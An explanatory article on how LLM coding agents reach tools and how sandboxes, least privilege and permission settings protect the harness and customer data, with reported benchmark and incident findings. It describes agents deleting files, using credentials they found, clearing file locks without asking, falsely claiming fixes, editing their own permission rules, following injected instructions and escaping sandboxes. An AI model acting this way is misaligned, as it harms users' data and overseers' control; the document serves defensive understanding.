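# Sandboxing and standard tool interfaces for LLM agents: protecting the agent's own code and customer data

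## How an LLM agent runs and what it can reach

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it has finished the task. Many agents write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, can run on a programmer's own computer, where they edit files and run commands much as the programmer would.

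This access makes agents useful, but it also lets them do damage. An agent that can edit files may be able to overwrite the files that control it. An agent that can query a company's database may be able to delete or leak customer records. Engineers limit such damage with operating-system restrictions, database permissions, approval prompts and backups. How well these work depends a good deal on how the agent connects to its tools.

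In a hypothetical example, an online bookshop has a website and a database containing the names, addresses and past orders of several thousand customers. The owner runs one agent on a laptop, both to change the shop's software and to answer questions from the customer database, such as which of last week's orders have not shipped. The database password is in a file in the same folder as the software, because that was the easiest place to put it.

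### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the owner types the question about last week's orders. The program that receives it is the harness, not the model. A harness is ordinary software that sends text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and enforces permissions. (Some authors call it a scaffold. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, counts the control loop, the tool definitions and the management of state and context as its main parts.)

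Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces the sequence inside Codex. Applied to the bookshop, it runs roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the owner's question, some standing instructions, a note on the current folder, and a list of tools. Each tool has a schema, which is a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and permitted arguments. The schema for Codex's shell tool includes a command to execute, a folder to run it in and a time limit, and only the command is compulsory.
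2. The harness sends the prompt over the network to a server that runs the model.
3. The model produces either an ordinary message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for a named action with given arguments. Here the call names the shell tool, and its argument is a command that queries the orders table.
4. The harness parses the request and applies its permission rules. If the rules allow the call, the harness asks the operating system to start the command. Unless something narrows its rights, the new process can open any file that the owner's account can open, including the one with the database password.
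5. The command prints its result. The harness adds that output to the conversation, tagged with the identifier of the call, and sends the conversation back to the model.

Steps 3 to 5 then repeat until the model produces an ordinary message. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

The model only produces requests to use tools, and other software carries them out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." For a few tools, such as web search, that software runs on the provider's servers instead of the user's machine.

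This offers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. No person looks at the proposal between step 3 and step 4 unless the harness pauses to ask. Also, a schema constrains the form of a request, and how much that limits the effect depends on the tool. If the bookshop's agent had a single tool that accepted an order number and returned a delivery status, the owner could learn nearly everything the agent could do from the schema. But a shell tool accepts any command, and a command can start any program on the laptop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states this directly: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

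Step 5 also matters for privacy. If the query returns two hundred names and addresses, Codex sends them to the model provider's server in the next request. It sends them again in the request after that, because it resends the conversation each time until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If the model runs on the owner's own hardware, the data doesn't go to a provider's server. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) includes both local and remote models in its general description of an agent.

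An agent can also use tools from outside its harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how AI applications discover and call external tools and data sources. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, and the bookshop might run one that searches its customer database. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes such protocols as machine-readable contracts that replace improvised coordination through prompts. These contracts govern the form of messages but do not confine the server. Bolin points out that Codex restricts its own shell tool but not the tools that MCP servers provide, which must enforce their own limits.

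### What counts as the agent's own code

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, the tools are like system calls (programs' requests for files or network access), and the harness is like the kernel, the core program that grants or refuses those requests.

An agent's harness is often less protected than a kernel. A kernel runs beneath ordinary programs, and the hardware helps keep them from altering it. In many of the open, extensible agents that Pirch and colleagues examine, the model's output, tools, memory and file access all have the same level of trust. The bookshop's laptop is similar if the owner has added no protection. The harness runs as an ordinary program under the owner's account, and that account can edit most of the files that govern the harness.

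People who worry about an agent changing "the code that runs it" may mean any of five things, and the agent's access to them differs a lot. The last column below assumes no special write protection.

| Part | Where it usually lies | Can an agent on the user's computer write to it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The provider's servers | No, unless the model runs on the same computer |
| Harness program | A program folder on the computer | Often, if the user's own account installed it |
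| Settings and start-up hooks | The project folder and the user's home folder | Usually; an organisation's centrally managed settings are the main exception |
| Stored instructions and memory | The project folder and the user's home folder | Yes, and some agents write memory files by design |
| Tests and graders | Tests in the project folder; other graders often elsewhere | Tests yes, separate graders usually not |

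The weights are the numbers that training produced, and they largely determine what text the model generates. An agent that uses a hosted model only exchanges messages with the provider's server, so no command on the laptop can alter the weights. But the agent may be able to change which model it uses. Codex lets users configure the server address where it sends prompts, so anyone or anything that can edit that configuration can point Codex at a different model.

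The harness program consists of one or more ordinary files. If the owner installed it without administrator rights, commands run under the owner's account can normally overwrite it, and the altered version would typically take effect at the next start. Some agents can change their own code by design. Pirch and colleagues describe a generation of general-purpose agents, the best known being the open-source OpenClaw, that can extend themselves by installing third-party additions or modifying their own code.

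Settings are easier to change than the program, and they can matter just as much. Claude Code reads its permission rules from plain text files, one in the user's home folder and two in the project folder. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, when a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves that choice as a rule in a project file. It also applies most edits to these files, including edits to permissions, without a restart. An agent with write access to such a file could therefore loosen its own rules and act under them in the same session.

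The same files can hold hooks, which are shell commands that the user defines and Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. Anthropic warns in its documentation that these commands run "with your full user permissions" and can modify or delete any file the user can. A line of text in a settings file can therefore cause a program to run later without the model issuing a tool call for it.

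An organisation can prevent the user, and therefore the agent, from changing some of these settings. Anthropic gives an example of a centrally deployed settings file that turns off the mode for skipping permission prompts and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project files. The bookshop, with one owner and one laptop, probably has no such file.

Programmers write standing instructions for an agent in files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the harness adds their text to the prompt. Claude Code also keeps "auto memory", notes that the agent writes about the user's corrections and preferences. The harness loads the first part of the memory index at the start of every conversation. Anthropic describes both kinds of file as "context, not enforced configuration". If the bookshop's owner writes "never delete customer records" in CLAUDE.md, the sentence will probably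 help, but it won't stop a delete command that the model produces anyway. Pirch and colleagues similarly point out that later text in the conversation can override any security guidance in the text files that shape other agents. Changes to these files still matter, because a bad note, once saved, can influence every later session.

The fifth item, tests and graders, determines whether people accept the agent's work but plays no part in running it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, and for coding work the usual grader is a suite of tests. The bookshop's tests are beside the code they check, in the agent's workspace (the folder where it is meant to work and may normally write). The owner wants the agent to add tests there, but the same access would let it weaken a test that its code fails, so that a broken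 checkout page would pass. A company that evaluates agents can avoid this by keeping its graders on a separate system, which is harder for a bookshop that keeps everything in one folder.

### Two harms to customer data and three causes

The customer database is a separate problem because an agent can do serious harm there without changing any of its own files. It can destroy records or disclose them, and a defence against one harm may be useless against the other.

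An agent needs write permission to destroy data. Destruction includes deleting the orders table, but also less obvious damage, such as an update that puts the wrong address on four hundred accounts and goes unnoticed for a month. Restoring from a good backup repairs most of this damage, but the agent's own undo features may not. Claude Code saves copies of files before it edits them, but according to its documentation, it can't do this for actions that affect databases and other remote systems.

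To disclose the shop's data, an agent needs only permission to read it and a way to send it out, such as an upload, an email, a public web page or an answer to the wrong person. Backups do not help, because the harm is that someone else has the data, not that the shop has lost it. A read-only database password therefore deals with only half of the problem, since the agent can still disclose what it reads.

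Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The most ordinary is an honest mistake about what an action will affect. For example, the bookshop's agent needs an empty database to run some tests, and it clears the live database it is connected to because it mistakes it for a test copy.

An overeager action goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, although the task itself is harmless. Suppose the owner asks for a sales report, and the query fails because the agent's login can't read one of the tables. The agent searches the laptop, finds an administrator password in an old configuration file, and uses it. The agent understood the goal, and the report may well be correct, but the owner never authorised it to use that password. Anthropic says this behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

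In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads as material for its task, and the agent follows them. For example, a customer of the bookshop could type into the delivery-notes field that whoever processes the order should also send the latest customer list to a certain address. When the owner asks about late deliveries weeks later, the agent's query returns that note with the rest of the row, and the model may act on it. The attacker can do this through a form on the website, without an account on the laptop or a database password.

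This can happen because tool output reaches the model in the same conversation as the owner's requests. Codex marks its messages with roles that indicate how much weight each should have, but the model still has to apply that weighting.

Anthropic also lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Its answer to all four is to block the action. That seems right for a block outside the model, since a database that rejects a delete command does so whatever the reason for the command. The cause matters more for measures that work through the model. Clearer instructions might well prevent the mix-up over the test database, but they are a much weaker defence against someone who can keep rewriting the delivery note until it works.

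### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions a running program can use, and these limits are enforced outside the model. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex the limits also apply to programs that the agent's commands start, such as test runners, and that a full-access setting removes them. The strength of the limits depends on the operating system and the sandbox's configuration.

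Least privilege is the principle that each program should have only the access its task requires. The permission profiles in OpenAI's *Permissions* apply this older principle. Each profile is a named set of rules about which files a command may read or write and which network destinations it may reach. In the bookshop, the agent needs to read only a few columns of one table to answer a question about late orders, and it needs no real customer records to redesign the checkout page. The owner's agent currently does both jobs from the same account, which can read and delete everything.

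## What agents have damaged and how often they overstep

An agent with as much access as the bookshop's can do a lot of harm, but it is hard to know how often agents do. Public bug reports describe failures but don't include the number of sessions that had no problems. Benchmarks produce rates, but only for situations that researchers chose.

### Damage in public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. It excludes duplicates and cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Most of the reports are GitHub issues (205), and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The team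 also built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

Of the 290 reports, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 describe exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 describe weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated effect.

The damage figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes cases where the answer was unknown. Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaks of secrets at 17%. Overwriting can be as destructive as deletion. One agent replaced a whole file of passwords and keys with a single setting.

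In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. Anthropic's Cowork agent copied iCloud placeholders, which contained no data, and then deleted the originals, so the user lost 110 legal documents.

Users could not fully recover from the damage in 40% of cases (23% were total losses and 17% were partial losses). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, such as restoring from a backup, and 31% were easy to fix.

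In 68% of cases the agent carried on as though nothing had happened, in 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it made false statements, such as claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. Most users (83%) noticed the damage immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% had not noticed. Security researchers reported the cases in this last group, which typically involved theft of passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher, because people can't report a leak they don't know about.

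The bookshop's owner can't use these percentages to estimate how likely an accident is, because nobody knows the total number of sessions the 290 reports came from. The owner can't use them to rank products either. Claude Code may have more reports than Cursor because it had more users or a busier public issue tracker. People also probably don't report mistakes they fixed in a minute, which would make the share of permanent losses look larger than it is.

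### Why one mistake was enough

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports. They labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Many reports have several causes. At least 96 involve both the model and the harness, since those two counts add up to 386 and there are only 290 reports.

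| Where the failure lay | Cause | Reports | One case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | While reorganising a folder, Claude Code deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived |
| Model | Ignored or lost instructions | 56 | Claude Code discarded three days of set-aside work with a command that CLAUDE.md prohibited |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | Instructions in a web page led a Gemini agent to read passwords and send them to an attacker |
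| Harness | Failed guardrails | 147 | OpenCode's rules kept its file-reading tool away from a password file, so the agent read the file with a shell command |
| Harness | Rules too rigid for the task | 130 | A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project |
| User | Automatic approval | 80 | Cursor, running without approval prompts, deleted everything on a user's computer, including itself |
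| User | Uninformative prompts | 31 | A Codex prompt displayed only the first of several chained commands |

Agents take wrong actions because of small technical slips as well as misunderstandings. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell interprets `~` as the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder.

In 28 of the reports about instructions, the harness had removed the instruction when it shortened the conversation. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because the model no longer receives the instruction.

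The harness's higher count doesn't mean harnesses make more mistakes than models. When a model issues a bad command and the harness lets it through, both count as causes. Some reports also describe no damage, only a harness that kept asking for permission after the user had chosen "allow every time". They belong in the study because such prompts push people to turn protection off, but they raise the harness's total.

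### Measuring overeager actions

To measure how often agents overstep, researchers need to run them on a fixed set of tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark for this called OverEager-Gen. All of its requests are harmless, and an agent can complete each task without overstepping.

In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five, whereas a cautious agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest.

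The benchmark counts an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changed something on the computer or read something that the scenario marks as sensitive. Each scenario has a set of traps, which are rules that detect particular overeager actions, and a run is overeager if it sets off at least one. An ordinary program applies the rules to a log of the agent's commands and tool calls and to copies of the folder from before and after the run. It scores task completion separately, since an agent can finish the job and still overstep. In one run, the user asked the agent to deploy a service to a test server. The agent searched the command history for a database password, saved the password in a settings file and completed the job.

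The team wrote 101 starting scenarios covering 24 kinds of overstepping, and software varied them to make 505 candidates. The team tested whether each candidate could be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones by comparing three scripted behaviours: cautious, moderate and overeager. Each script had to set off every trap that the previous one did, and the overeager script had to set off more than the cautious one. No candidate failed this test, and the five that the team dropped were all duplicates.

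The remaining 500 scenarios produced about 7,500 runs across 15 combinations of four products (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands) and six models. The team switched off approval prompts, so the rates describe what agents do when nobody has to approve their actions.

The program that scores the runs is somewhat strict. In a sample of 50 runs, it flagged 25 as overeager, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags. The reviewers found no overeager runs that the program missed.

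### What happens when the prompt states the limits

The team also ran a smaller test on 76 hand-picked scenarios, each in two versions. The versions were identical except that one included a block of text headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent had permission to do.

Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios when the block was in place and in 13 (17.1%) when it was not. Without the block, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, another Chinese model.

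Stating the limits in a benchmark's prompts avoids disputes about what the user authorised, but it also changes what the benchmark measures. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so an agent normally has to infer the limits from the request and the files it finds. When the prompt lists them, the agent only has to compare each action with the list. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 would have received a perfect score on a benchmark that always included the list, and that score would not have shown how it behaves with ordinary requests.

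The size of the effect is much less certain. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the traps, the difference between no statement and an explicit one shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 (14.4% against 11.8%), which could easily be chance. The small test was also unstable. Two versions with different random seeds gave 21.1% and 6.6% for MiniMax-M2.7 without the block.

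*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, repeats the 17.1% figure without these qualifications, giving it as the upper end of the rates "under realistic prompting". The figure is one model's result on 76 chosen scenarios, and another model did worse on the same scenarios. The survey's more useful finding is that none of the papers it covers on access control addresses overeager actions, many of which access controls could block.

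### Different tests, different rankings

The same team soon built a second benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which looks for each agent's weak points. They ran four products with five models, and 19.51% of the 10,000 runs were overeager. Their software gave each agent more of the kinds of scenario that had already led it to overstep, and it added mild pressure to the prompts or files. It also counted any net addition or removal of files in the workspace as overstepping, even one that the user might have welcomed. The team therefore describes the results as elicitation rates, not as estimates of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

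Both benchmarks tested Sonnet 4.6 in all four products:

| Product running Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager runs in OverEager-Gen | Overeager runs in SNARE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from the lowest rate to the highest. In the first paper, Qu and colleagues said its rate was low because it stops to ask before continuing, but the second result suggests that this explanation is incomplete or wrong. Some of the change could come from the broader counting rule, which now treats an agent that leaves a scratch file behind as overeager, but it's unclear whether the rule explains all of it. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a product.

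Both benchmarks do show that the harness matters a great deal. In SNARE, the harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation in rates and the model for 21%. The remaining 23% came from particular pairings of harness and model.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the two benchmarks. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three newer models in November 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions that programmers had made public, cut each one partway through, and had the tested model take over as the agent. Another model wrote the user's messages and the tool results, steering towards one of three situations. This gave 900 audits.

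The situation made far more difference than the model:

- When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits. These rates may be too low, because in some audits the agent never came across the login.
- When the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, the models went ahead and changed files in 6% to 31% of audits. Kimi K3 did so most often.
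- When the file that the agent needed to edit was read-only, the models tried to get around the restriction in 87% to 94% of audits.

The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because an agent could reasonably mistake a read-only file for a permissions error. But in one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra found a second lock on the file, which it could not have mistaken for an error. It said it would clear this lock too, as if that were a routine repair, and made its edit. It didn't ask the user first or restore the lock afterwards.

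Lim and Neo then added a rule to the project instructions against editing such files or changing their permissions, and repeated the read-only audits. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped trying to get around the restriction, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 audits.

Developers have much more data on their own models, though they mostly publish comparisons between models. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but says the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes them to achieve a user's goal. *Claude Code*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documents, describes a test that replayed real sessions from just before a model did something destructive. In sessions where Opus 4.6 had acted destructively, it did so again about 40% of the time, compared with about 15% for the newer Mythos Preview. These rates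 are high partly because the test used only sessions in which a model had already acted destructively.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates were low. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the successor model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

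Even a low rate can mean lost files when many people use a model. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to the news site The Decoder. The model was trying to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and it deleted the folder by mistake. This happened when users gave Codex full access to the computer and ran it without a sandbox.

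## How an operating system confines an agent's commands

Codex's usual sandbox would almost certainly have stopped GPT-5.6 from deleting users' home folders. Those folders lie outside the workspace, so the operating system would have blocked the deletion.

An operating system can confine an agent's commands because ordinary programs don't access the disk or the network directly. They make system calls to the kernel, which allows or refuses each one based on the program's rights, regardless of the reason for the call.

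Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives a program's requests. Process sandboxes and containers use the kernel of the host, the real computer. gVisor puts a substitute kernel in front of the host's, and a virtual machine runs a complete kernel of its own. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, since a program that can't reach the host's kernel can't easily exploit a bug in it.

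### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs a program on the ordinary computer with some of its rights removed. Coding agents mostly rely on four mechanisms:

- Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that gives a program a private view of the computer, using a kernel feature known as namespaces. In that view, a folder can be read-only or missing, and there may be no network at all.
- Landlock is part of the Linux kernel. The program keeps its normal view of the disk, but the kernel checks each access against a list of permitted folders and network ports.
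- Seccomp, also part of the Linux kernel, filters system calls by type. It can stop a program from mounting disks, for example. It can't safely judge file paths, because the program could change the path in memory after the check.
- Seatbelt is built into macOS. The kernel there enforces a written policy on files, network connections and system services.

Limits on file and network access leave a gap, because a sandboxed program may be able to get an unsandboxed one to act for it. Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that on macOS, commands run by the Zed code editor's agent can't reach the system services that launch other programs, since anything launched that way would run outside the sandbox. Linux has similar weak points. For example, Anthropic warns that a command with access to Docker's control socket effectively has access to the whole computer.

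### The bookshop's tests in a sandbox

Suppose the bookshop's laptop runs Linux and the owner has turned on Claude Code's sandbox. The agent has changed the checkout page and now runs the shop's tests. With the default limits that Anthropic documents, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The harness starts bubblewrap and passes it the test command, along with the rules for each folder.
2. Bubblewrap sets up a private view of the disk, in which the shop's folder and a temporary folder are writable and nearly everything else is read-only. It then starts the test program inside that view.
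3. The test program saves its results in the shop's folder. The kernel allows the write.
4. One badly written test saves a sample invoice in the owner's Documents folder. The owner's account can write there, so this would normally work. Here the kernel returns the error "Read-only file system", and the Documents folder stays as it was.
5. The test program starts a second program to turn the invoice into a PDF, and that program tries to write to the same folder. It has inherited the private view from its parent, so it gets the same error.
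6. The harness sends the output, including the errors, to the model. The model can fix the test or ask for more access.

A filter on command text can't do step 5, because it receives only the command to run the tests, not the programs that the tests then start.

The sandbox would probably also keep the agent from accidentally clearing the live database while preparing a test. Sandboxed commands can't reach the network directly, and most database drivers can't use the indirect route that Claude Code provides.

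But a bad command can still delete the shop's own software, because that software is in the workspace, which the agent is allowed to change. Commands can also read nearly the whole disk by default, including files that contain passwords. This is why Anthropic says a sandbox needs to limit both files and the network. If the network is open, a command can send out the passwords it reads. If the whole disk is writable, a command can alter other programs on the computer and use them to reach the network.

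### What a process sandbox costs

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a process sandbox for agents from Landlock and seccomp. It needs Linux kernel 6.12 or later but no administrator rights. On their workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. Redis, an in-memory database, ran as fast inside the sandbox as outside it, within the normal variation between runs.

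Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that can be settled in advance, such as which folders are writable. A supervisor, which is a trusted program outside the sandbox, makes the remaining decisions. For instance, when a sandboxed program tries to connect to a website, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against a list and uses that same copy to make the connection, so the program can't swap the address after the check. In a test with short messages, this added about 35 microseconds to each round trip, which is negligible compared with the seconds an agent waits for a model.

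The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a command is running. For example, it could allow network access while the command installs packages and withdraw it when the tests start.

Developers can use Sandlock to split a job into stages with different rights. For example, in a job that produces a report for a bookshop, one stage could read customer records without network access, then pass order totals to a second stage that can upload them but can't open the records. Sandlock doesn't inspect what passes between the stages, so an attacker who controlled the first stage could pass on names and addresses instead of totals.

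Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and connecting to an unlisted address, and Sandlock gave the right result each time. These checks are evidence that the rules work as written, but they don't show that the rules would hold up against a determined attack. Sandlock isn't designed to protect against flaws in the kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many customers.

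### Containers and the runc flaw

A container packages a program with its own set of files and gives it a separate view of processes and the network. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. Containers use largely the same kernel features as bubblewrap, so they aren't automatically harder to break out of than a process sandbox. Their practical advantage is that they normally start without the user's files, so a command in a container can't read the user's SSH keys unless someone has put them there.

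Containers take longer to start. In Wang and Zheng's test, a trivial command took roughly a quarter of a second in Docker, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. Redis also handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did without isolation.

Fetching software can take far longer than setting up the isolation. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image (its packaged files) was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack one layer with three large Python packages. Their system avoids much of this delay by keeping a small set of memory snapshots in which common packages are already loaded. Restoring a snapshot took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, while loading one package from disk took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds in the slowest case they tried.

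All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one affects them all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Containers also depend on the runtime, the program that sets each one up. Docker and many other systems use a runtime named runc. At the end of January 2024, Sarai warned vendors that a flaw in runc allowed full breakouts (*runc*, 2024).

The flaw, CVE-2024-21626, involved a file descriptor, a program's handle on an open file or folder. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024), runc 1.1.11 and earlier accidentally left one open. An attacker could use it to start a process in the container whose working folder was on the host's disk, and from there reach the host's files. Some variants of the attack could overwrite programs on the host. The flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and OSV lists version 1.1.12 as the fix.

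The flaw was in the boundary that runc set up, which the kernel enforced correctly. Anyone who has updated runc since early 2024 is safe from this flaw, but containers will always depend on both the runtime and the shared kernel.

### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, which Google developed, runs containers behind a substitute kernel. The substitute, the Sentry, is an ordinary program on the host. When a command in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry does the work itself. gVisor's documentation stresses that the Sentry doesn't pass these calls through to the host's kernel, although it makes a limited set of its own calls when it needs something from the host.

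An attacker would therefore usually have to find a flaw in the Sentry first. Even then, seccomp filters and other layers would restrict what the attacker could do, according to gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023).

The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. gVisor's *Production guide* says that databases and other programs that read and write a lot will slow down, while programs that mostly calculate will slow down little or not at all. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare setting, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and about 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. This had little effect on the agents, because each request to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. A test suite that opens thousands of files would probably slow down more.

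A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer. The agent's commands run on the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, separates this kernel from the host with help from the processor. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the devices it imitates to reach the host.

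Firecracker makes small virtual machines with very few emulated devices, which leaves less to attack. *Tracekit Box* uses it to run every job in its own virtual machine, and reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Kata Containers runs each container, or small group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine and lets developers keep their usual container tools.

The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng. They measured Sandlock's themselves, but the others are approximate figures they list for comparison.

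| Isolation | Kernel that handles the command's requests | What a flaw would have to be in | Start-up time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The host's | The host's kernel, the sandbox's rules or its supervisor | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel or the container runtime | 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) |
| gVisor | The Sentry, in front of the host's | The Sentry, and then the layers around it | 200 ms |
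| Virtual machine | Its own | The hypervisor or its imitated devices | 100 ms (Firecracker) |

Judging by Firecracker's figure, a sandbox with stronger isolation doesn't always start more slowly. But a full desktop virtual machine takes longer to start than a minimal one, and every virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel.

Even the stronger types protect only what stays outside the boundary. If the owner shares the shop's folder with a virtual machine, an agent inside the machine can still delete the folder's contents.

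Models may be able to find flaws in these boundaries. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturates its public benchmark of container escapes. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) recounts a real case in which OpenAI's agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of their sandbox and onto the internet, where they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

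### Sandboxes by the thousand

Companies that run many agents often put them on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a group of machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project designed for code written by a model. An operator can run each sandbox with gVisor or Kata and keep a pool of sandboxes ready to reduce the wait for a new one.

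Google offers Agent Sandbox as a managed service with gVisor, and Microsoft offers managed Kata virtual machines. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, however, customers have to install and update gVisor or Kata themselves.

Amazon's own engineers chose weaker isolation for one very large system. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for training coding agents. The sandboxes are ordinary runc containers that share a kernel, and the agent's code runs as administrator inside them. Firecracker and Kata would have required either whole physical servers or virtual machines that can run other virtual machines. gVisor only partly supported the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outgoing traffic.

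This is a reasonable choice for running code from Amazon's own models on Amazon's own machines, but it would be a poor one for a service where strangers run agents side by side. Yan and colleagues say they don't claim protection against a malicious neighbour.

When 16 client programs requested 10,000 sandboxes at once, Sandman delivered them all in 308 seconds, and a tuned version of Agent Sandbox took 547. Keeping spare sandboxes ready would shorten the wait, but each one reserves memory and processor time and suits only one kind of task. In the sampled training runs, sandboxes already spent 74% to 91% of their time idle, waiting for the model.

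In one check, the team found that six containers labeled as unable to send traffic out could all reach the internet. The label did nothing unless a patched version of Sandman's software had installed a block on outgoing traffic. Sandman now uses the label only when it also installs the block.

### Which coding agents use a sandbox by default

Codex turns on its sandbox by default when it runs on a user's computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the mechanisms as Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, and a separate sandbox for Windows. Claude Code's sandbox was off by default as of October 2026. Users can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file.

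| | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The workspace, including temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
| Network access from the sandbox | Off | No sites allowed at first; new ones need approval |
| Windows without a Linux layer | Has its own sandbox | Runs commands without a sandbox |

The first row probably matters most for a user like the bookshop's owner, who may never open the settings. Codex also recommends read-only access for a folder without version control, which records past changes so that programmers can recover old files.

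Other products vary even more. Of the 13 open-source coding agents whose code Rombaut examined, five ran commands in Docker containers, while Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode ran them in the user's shell with no isolation. However, Prasakis lists Gemini among the products with a built-in sandbox, so the sandbox may be optional, or newer than the version Rombaut examined.

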